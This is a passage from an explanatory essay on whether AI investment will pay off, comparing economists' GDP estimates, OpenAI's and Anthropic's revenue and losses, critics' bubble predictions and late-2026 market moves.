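Acemoglu approached the same question through the whole economy. He started from a study estimating that about 20% of tasks in the US economy, weighted by value, are exposed to AI. Another study, of computer vision, suggested that companies could automate only 23% of exposed tasks at a profit within ten years. Multiplying the two gives 4.6% of all tasks. Two experiments suggested average savings of 27% on labor costs, and labor accounts for a little over half of total costs, so the gain in productivity is about

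0.046 × 0.27 × 0.53 ≈ 0.66%

He lowered this to 0.53% because some tasks are hard for AI to learn. Companies would also invest more in equipment, bringing the GDP gain to about 0.9% over the decade.

Joseph Briggs, an economist at Goldman, used a similar method and expected GDP to be 6.1% higher by 2034. Two assumptions explain more than 80% of the difference between their productivity estimates. Briggs assumed that AI would automate 25% of tasks once companies had fully adopted it, even if that took more than ten years. He also counted the output of new kinds of work and of displaced workers who find other jobs. Acemoglu left this out, saying that new tasks are "not a law of nature". Briggs cited research showing that 60% of American workers are in occupations that did not exist in 1940.

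Acemoglu excluded a third experiment, in which programmers using an AI assistant saved 56%, because the programming task was too simple to be representative. Coding has since become one of AI's most profitable uses, so excluding it looks like a small mistake. Including the experiment raises average savings to 36% and his 0.66% estimate to about 0.88%.

The number of tasks matters more. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that people were using AI for 5.7% of work tasks at the end of 2025. This exceeds Acemoglu's ten-year forecast of 4.6% with most of the ten years left, but the two figures measure different things, since someone can use AI for a task without saving any money. Todd sees no large effect on GDP or employment so far. Neither economist expected one this early, so its absence is little help in deciding which of them is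 right.

Their disagreement matters to whether the data centers can earn back their cost. The US economy produced about $29 trillion in 2024, so an extra 0.9% is roughly $260 billion a year, and 6.1% is nearly $1.8 trillion. If Acemoglu is right, American output would grow by far too little to repay spending at the 2026 rate. The rest would have to come from other countries or from money that customers now spend on something else. According to Lichtenberg, George Lee of the Goldman Sachs Global Institute expects total spending on AI infrastructure to reach $7 trillion to $8 trillion. Lee is more optimistic than Covello, but he also thinks that taking over existing profits would not repay that much and that only new economic activity could. Acemoglu had no strong view about how much of the spending would be wasted.

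### Revenue so far

Revenue has grown faster than most forecasters expected. According to Todd, superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting world events, expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026. By his figures, they passed $100 billion in July. Even *AI 2027*, a scenario of unusually fast progress, put the largest AI company's annualized revenue at only $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's was around $65 billion. Todd's own median forecast of $225 billion for leading AI companies by the end of the year may be too high.

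Companies choose how to calculate annualized revenue, so those figures need care. *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) reports that OpenAI put its annualized revenue at about $50 billion in October 2026, $20 billion less than it had told investors a month earlier. Revenue for a completed quarter is more reliable. Anthropic's was $17 billion in the third quarter, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. OpenAI's was $10 billion, almost triple the figure a year earlier, according to *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (The Straits Times, 2026). Together they earned $27 billion, an annual rate of $108 billion, so the superforecasters underestimated revenue on this measure too.

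Anthropic's annualized revenue had reached about $81 billion by the end of October, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). Adding OpenAI's $50 billion brings the total to about $131 billion. If chips last five years and bring in the same revenue each year, Cahn's four totals require about $630 billion a year once all of 2026's chips are running. Without the 2026 chips, many of which are not yet installed, they require about $330 billion a year.

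OpenAI and Anthropic are only part of the market. Google sells its own models, and Google and Meta also use AI chips to improve search and advertising, where the extra revenue is hard to separate out. Adding the cloud companies' AI sales to the total would count some revenue twice, because much of it comes from OpenAI and Anthropic paying for computing power.

The gap is large, but growth could close it quickly. Both companies' revenue rose by nearly 50% in the third quarter. At that rate, revenue would grow from $131 billion to more than $630 billion in about a year. But Anthropic's growth had slowed from 144% the quarter before, and each further year of spending raises the revenue needed to repay it. Microsoft alone expected to spend about $190 billion in 2026, 61% more than in 2025, according to Estrada (2026).

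### Profit so far

Revenue helps to repay the data centers only if it exceeds the cost of earning it. OpenAI's adjusted operating loss grew from $10.1 billion in the second quarter to $10.9 billion in the third. The third-quarter figure leaves out $2.6 billion of pay in shares, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026). The loss shrank from $1.50 to $1.09 per dollar of revenue, but customers still covered less than half of OpenAI's costs. Much of the money OpenAI pays cloud companies, which they count as AI revenue, therefore comes from OpenAI's investors.

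Anthropic is much closer to breaking even. It made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and an operating loss of $567 million in the third. Excluding share-based pay and some charitable charges, it kept 15 cents of each dollar of revenue in the third quarter, down from 19 cents. Its net loss for the first half of the year was $80.7 billion, but $72.4 billion of this was an accounting charge for the rising value of notes that investors can convert into shares. Its operations brought in $3.9 billion of cash over the same period, according to *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026).

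Anthropic has also committed to $900.9 billion of future costs, nearly all for computing, and expects to incur $451.6 billion of that by the end of 2030, EconoTimes reports. The $451.6 billion averages about $108 billion a year, more than the company's annualized revenue in October. Its small adjusted profit shows that selling AI can cover today's computing bills, but doesn't show that it can cover these future costs.

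In June 2026, before Anthropic published its accounts, Covello reviewed his case on a Goldman podcast. He conceded that AI had advanced quickly and that consumers' adoption of it had been "magnificent", well beyond what he expected. He had also predicted that hyperscalers would restrain their spending if their shares lagged for long enough, but they had spent more. Lichtenberg reports that he still maintained profits had become more distant, because companies had spent so much more and many were losing more money on AI than two years before. He thought chipmakers could not keep taking nearly all the gains at their customers' expense, and he now preferred hyperscalers' shares to chipmakers'.

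Anthropic's accounts count against the part about AI companies, and OpenAI's growing losses support it. But Covello's deciding question was whether the businesses that buy AI make or save money with it. AI companies' sales are only indirect evidence of that, because a business may pay for a while in the hope of gains that never come. Renewals after the novelty has worn off would be better evidence.

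Covello said that if people were still saying it was early two years later, in 2028, "we might have a challenge". According to Fernholz, Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, notes that the hyperscalers all expect a steep rise in free cash flow, the cash left after capital expenditure, that same year. They could also produce such a rise by building fewer data centers, so it would count as repayment only if AI revenue rose too.

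## Is there a market bubble, and how have predictions of a crash fared?

Share prices depend on the profits investors expect, so they can collapse years before anyone knows whether the data centers have paid for themselves. Nvidia's shares reached a record $243.37 in early October 2026 and were 43% lower by early December, according to *Nvidia-Aktie 43% unter Allzeithoch* (2026). By then, critics had been warning of a crash for more than three years, and how well their warnings hold up depends heavily on the date one measures from.

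### Marcus's forecasts

Marcus dates his first warnings about a possible AI bubble to two newsletter posts from August 2023, one of them titled *What if Generative AI turned out to be a Dud?* A year later he went further with *Why the collapse of the Generative AI bubble may be imminent*. In his predictions for 2026, he wrote that 2025 "will be known as the year of the peak bubble". He placed the turning point in September 2025, when Oracle's shares had soared on news of huge cloud contracts. He also wrote that 2026 would probably be the year "it all falls apart", though he didn't know whether this would be sudden or gradual. He reasoned that LLMs are unreliable and that unreliable products can earn only limited profits.

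Nvidia's share price, adjusted for a later share split, gives a rough idea of what happened after each warning.

| Marcus's claim | Nvidia share price at the time | Change by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| August 2023: there may be a bubble | about $45 | roughly tripled |
| Early August 2024: collapse may be imminent | about $107 | up about 30% |
| September 2025 was the peak | about $187 by the end of the month | down about 26% |

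Anyone who sold Nvidia shares after either of the first two warnings would have done better to keep them, even after the drop in late 2026. The third warning looks better, but the shares rose another 30% before they fell. Marcus had allowed for this by writing that "valuations may go up before they fall". That makes his forecast of a peak very hard to refute, because it lets prices go higher later, which the word "peak" ordinarily rules out.

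The valuations of AI companies fit his forecast less well. Investors valued Anthropic at $183 billion in September 2025, and it went public at $1.5 trillion in November 2026 (Combs, 2026, *Anthropic IPO is largest in history, overtaking SpaceX*). Marcus had argued in August 2025 that nearly 500 AI startups were worth a combined $2.7 trillion while the whole sector earned perhaps $25 billion a year, or $108 of value for each dollar of revenue. At its offer price, Anthropic was worth about $19 for each dollar of its annualized revenue. Anthropic is one of the boom's most successful companies, so this comparison favors the boom. Still, its revenue has grown fast enough to justify a good part of the rise in its price.

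### Zitron's record

Zitron has made so many predictions that the choice of which to check matters a great deal. Luu asked ChatGPT for a list, without asking for right or wrong ones, and then read or skimmed the posts it linked to. He dropped predictions that he thought ChatGPT had misread, that no evidence could refute, or that were almost bound to come true. For example, he left out Zitron's prediction that OpenAI would either collapse or raise a lot more money. A Reddit user counted it as a failure because OpenAI had not collapsed, but OpenAI did raise the money, and a company with large losses has to do one or the other. Luu judged the rest to be generally wrong.

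Luu looks most closely at a November 2024 talk in which Zitron said of Meta that "it's a dying product, and it's kind of a dying company". Meta's revenue grew by 22% in both 2024 and 2025, and by 30% in the first half of 2026. Zitron's evidence was an outside firm's estimate that Facebook was losing monthly users, while Meta's own figures generally showed usage rising. Luu concedes that someone could reply that Meta is dying but hasn't died yet. But Zitron also said that Meta, Google and Microsoft no longer knew how to grow and were pushing AI out of desperation. The claim about growth can be checked, and all three increased their revenue by at least 14% in both 2024 and 2025. A better argument for Zitron's side is that Meta's operating profit rose by only 10% in the first half of 2026, because its costs grew faster than its sales.

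Google forecast that its Gemini chatbot would have 500 million users by the end of 2025. Zitron called this "so unrealistic that someone at Google should have been fired", referring to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Gemini reached 750 million. However, Google can put Gemini in front of people who already use its other products, so the number of users is weak evidence of what they would pay. Zitron also claimed that the coding tool Cursor had no realistic buyer, but it sold for $60 billion. That claim is more relevant to whether there is a market bubble.

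Luu's review is informal: ChatGPT picked the sample, one person judged it after four hours' sleep, and Luu says the review almost certainly contains several errors. He also has a very low opinion of Zitron's reasoning, which may have affected how close calls were judged. Zitron has defended his work in general as thorough, "which is frustrating for people that do not do thorough work". But the journalist Timothy B. Lee, whom Luu quotes, found that Zitron's spreadsheet of Anthropic's 2025 revenue counted ten days in March twice and treated two months as one. Zitron had taken the low total as a sign that something was wrong with Anthropic's figures.

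Zitron has since written that "it isn't super useful to attach things to time", and Luu finds that he now makes fewer dated predictions.

### The scare of August 2025

For about a week in August 2025, the predicted crash seemed to have started. GPT-5 had just disappointed many users. Altman then told reporters at a dinner, "When bubbles happen, smart people get overexcited about a kernel of truth." Soon afterwards, news spread of an MIT report that 95% of companies' generative AI pilots were failing. Lichtenberg (2025) reported in *‘It’s almost tragic’* that the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, had lost $1 trillion in value, and quoted Marcus as telling him, "We are off the cliff."

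A trillion dollars was only about 2% of the index's value. The index had fallen for five days in a row, but it rose on August 22 after Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, hinted at an interest rate cut. Because the decline ended after a remark about interest rates, it is weak evidence about AI in either direction.

The MIT report, *The GenAI Divide*, also had weaker evidence than the headlines implied. Its researchers interviewed people at 52 organizations, surveyed 153 senior leaders at conferences and reviewed more than 300 publicly announced AI projects. The sample was small and not random. The researchers counted a project as a success only if it went beyond a pilot and had a measurable effect, and they looked for financial results about six months after the pilot. Of the organizations, 60% had evaluated task-specific AI tools, 20% had reached a pilot and 5% had put a tool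 into regular use. So about a quarter of the organizations that ran a pilot succeeded, and most of the 95% in the headlines had never run one. More organizations, about 40%, had deployed general chatbots.

Professionals disagreed about share prices that summer. Torsten Slok of Apollo calculated in July that the ten largest companies in the S&P 500 were more overvalued relative to expected earnings than the ten largest had been in the 1990s. Savita Subramanian, a strategist at Bank of America, didn't think the index as a whole was in a bubble, but she thought building data centers was making technology companies more like manufacturers, and that investors should therefore pay less for each dollar of their earnings. Both work for financial firms, which have an interest in what investors believe.

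### How a crash could spread

In the dot-com crash, the technology-heavy Nasdaq index fell by almost 80% between spring 2000 and autumn 2002, and world share prices halved. Weldon recounts in *Is the AI bubble about to go pop* that the United States spent most of 2001 in recession. But the historian William Quinn told Harford that if banks stay away from a bubble, its bursting has limited effects, as in the 1840s.

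Lenders are now heavily involved in AI. 虎嗅网's *我们研究了914家AI公司，重新理解了泡沫* (2026) estimates that companies have issued more than $680 billion of AI-related bonds. The Open Markets Institute, a think tank, warned in October 2026 that financiers were repackaging data center debt and selling it to pension funds and university endowments. The institute compared this practice to the mortgage lending that led to the 2008 crisis, according to Wilkins (2026), in *New Analysis Finds Signs the AI Bubble Is About to Blow*.

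In *The AI Bubble and the U.S. Economy*, published in September 2025, the economist Servaas Storm argued that the world had reached "peak GenAI". That claim has held up poorly, but his point about debt doesn't depend on it. In a later paper, Storm warned that AI chips could become economically obsolete within two or three years, and the loans that pay for them may last longer. Suppose a company borrows $100 million for chips and repays $20 million a year, plus interest. If the chips stop earning money after three years, the company still owes $40 million, which it must repay from other income. A hyperscaler has plenty, but a company that only rents out AI chips may have none.

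Suppliers also invest in their own customers. If a chipmaker puts $10 billion into an AI company that spends it all on the chipmaker's products, the chipmaker reports $10 billion of revenue, although no outside customer has paid anything. If the AI company fails, the chipmaker loses both its investment and a customer. The investor Ruchir Sharma cites this circular financing in arguing that there is a bubble, in a *Foreign Affairs* essay translated in 虎嗅网's *谁会刺破AI泡沫？* (2026). He also expects hyperscalers to take on about $3 trillion of hidden debt over ten years through leases and other off-balance-sheet commitments. He thinks a rise in long-term interest rates could burst the bubble, because companies that depend on borrowing would struggle to keep expanding.

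Many people who have never chosen to invest in AI would also lose money in a crash. By late 2025, seven technology companies made up more than a third of the S&P 500, which weights companies by their market value. If a company that makes up 8% of the index loses half its value, the index falls by 4% even if no other share moves. Anyone whose pension is in a fund that tracks the index bears part of that loss.

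The direct loss to the American economy from a bust might be moderate. The economist Jason Furman estimated in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026) that building data centers had raised US GDP by only about 0.3%, because most of the money goes on imports. Adding the effect of the stock market boom brings the total to about 0.6%, which is roughly what the country would lose if both merely stopped. The loss could be larger in a crash, because frightened lenders and poorer households would cut other spending. Some of the damage would fall abroad, and Sharma names Japan, South Korea and Taiwan.

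### What can press coverage show?

In November 2026, London Business School published Grotteria and Othen's *New research suggests AI bubble bursting and to expect major market collapse* (2026), which put the probability of an AI bubble at 97%. For the study, economists at the school and at Cambridge used a large language model to go through about 796,000 articles from *The Economist*. Wilkins (2026) explains in *Academics Say AI Bubble May Be Bursting at This Exact Moment* that the model found roughly 468,000 with substantial discussion of financial markets and scored each for signs of speculation. The researchers fed the scores into three statistical models and compared the results with 22 known bubbles in ten countries.

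The 97% is the highest of three models' estimates for September 2026, and the other two are about 40%, according to 俄罗斯卫星通讯社's *研究：AI金融泡沫概率最高达97%* (2026). The gap suggests that the answer depends heavily on how the researchers combine the scores. Even 40% is high by historical standards, and the outlet reports that crashes followed whenever the index rose above 40% to 50%. But that pattern is based on only 22 bubbles.

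The researchers acknowledge that the press often warns of crashes that don't happen. Over the whole period, its coverage implied a 20% chance of a major crash within six months, but crashes followed only 5.7% of the time, according to 中财网's *AI股票9月泡沫概率高达97% 研报警示类似互联网泡沫* (2026). They therefore look at whether the warnings are stronger than usual. This helps, but how much is unclear because the sources describe the index's accuracy differently. 中财网 says the index detects 74% of bubble periods. Techkoll's *Studie uppskattar risken för AI-bubbla till 97 procent* (2026) gives 74% as the share of comparisons it gets right, which would be less impressive if each one compares a bubble period with an ordinary one, because guessing would get half of those right.

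There are other reasons for caution. The articles end in 2013, so the researchers extended the index by 13 years to reach the current boom. The language model was also presumably trained on later texts that describe how the dot-com boom ended, which could affect how it scores an article from 1999. Journalists also report what prominent people are worried about. 虎嗅网 counted 58 public warnings of an AI bubble from central banks, international organizations and investment firms in 2025 and 2026, compared with fewer than ten in the previous decade. Press alarm would probably have risen after that many warnings whether or not they were justified.

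Newspapers may be better evidence of speculation than of coming crashes. *Speculation in the UK, 1785-2019* (Quinn, Turner and Walker, 2025) used *The Times* to measure speculation in each month and found four distinct epochs. If the new index is also read as a measure of speculation, it shows that AI shares are attracting the kind of coverage that past manias did. It doesn't show when prices will fall, or by how much, and London Business School's headline about a "major market collapse" goes further than the 97% figure supports.

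A technology's usefulness can also help cause a bubble. *General-Purpose Technologies and Stock Market Bubbles* (Hirano, Kishi and Toda, 2026) presents a model in which the arrival of a technology as broadly useful as electricity makes a stock price bubble inevitable, even though investors expect that the bubble may collapse.

### The market in late 2026

Nvidia's fall is the most dramatic evidence that a crash has begun, but several things happened to the company at once. *Nvidia Just Had Its Worst 5 Days Since 2022* (Ehsan, 2026) lists a board investigation into its chief executive, Jensen Huang, a report that billions of dollars' worth of chips had reached China, and a high inflation figure. Huang resigned and returned on November 23, but four days later the shares were still about 48% below their record, so his absence can't be the whole explanation. The rest of the market was weak too,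 with US share indexes hitting seven-month lows on November 19, though this was far less severe than the dot-com crash.

Nvidia's quarterly revenue, meanwhile, was 103% higher than a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Shares Lose 26% Through Nov. 28 as Market Reassesses Valuation* (2026). The shares also cost about a quarter less than in September 2025, so investors were paying less than 40 cents for an amount of Nvidia revenue that had cost them a dollar then. Computing power also remained scarce enough in the third quarter that Anthropic paid extra to get it at short notice. But Nvidia's revenue comes from other companies' AI spending, and it would shrink if they cut back. GMO (2026), an investment firm that considers AI a bubble, similarly warned in January that investors were treating record earnings as if they would last forever.

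GMO also listed the usual signs that a bubble has peaked, including a collapse of the most speculative shares, and said they were not yet evident. One speculative company, the chatbot startup Character.ai, whose founders Google had hired away in a $2.7 billion deal, has since failed, filing for bankruptcy in October. Owen Lamont, a fund manager who had previously doubted that there was an AI bubble, recently raised his estimate of the chance that US shares are in a bubble to 70%, 中财网 reports.

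The RAND Forecasting Initiative's question about a 30% fall before the midterm elections shows how much a deadline can matter. Figures in IANS's *Nvidia loses $1.57 trillion in market value amid AI growth fears* (2026) imply that Nvidia's shares were about 15% below their record on November 2, the day before the vote. By the end of the month, they had fallen past the 30% threshold. But measured from March 2025, when a user proposed the question, they had not fallen.

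Investors were still willing to buy new AI shares. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion on November 19 in the largest initial public offering in history, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The shares cost $83 in the offering, briefly traded at almost $115 and closed just above $97, valuing the company at about $1.75 trillion. They rose 17% on a day when the wider market was falling, according to Stan's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (2026). Anthropic had set aside up to 20% of the shares for individual investors, according to Revell's *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (2026). Such demand is hard to reconcile with Marcus's forecast that everything would fall apart in 2026, but it does not rule out a bubble, since one would expect eager buyers in a bubble too.

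OpenAI has had more trouble. In June it was considering delaying its own offering because technology shares were volatile, PYMNTS's *OpenAI Weighs Delay of IPO as Tech Stock Volatility Rattles Advisers* (2026) reported. In September it ruled out going public in 2026, citing safety, according to The National's *OpenAI rules out 2026 IPO as Sam Altman flags AI safety risks* (2026). It now expects to go public in the first half of 2027 and wants to raise up to $20 billion privately before then, at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. In September it had hoped to raise $30 billion at $1.4 trillion or more, but investors were less interested than it expected, EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) reports. The lower valuation is still two and a half times the $500 billion at which OpenAI's employees sold shares in October 2025. But revenue from customers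 covers less than half of the company's costs, so if investors became much more reluctant, it would have to buy less computing power, and its suppliers' sales would fall.
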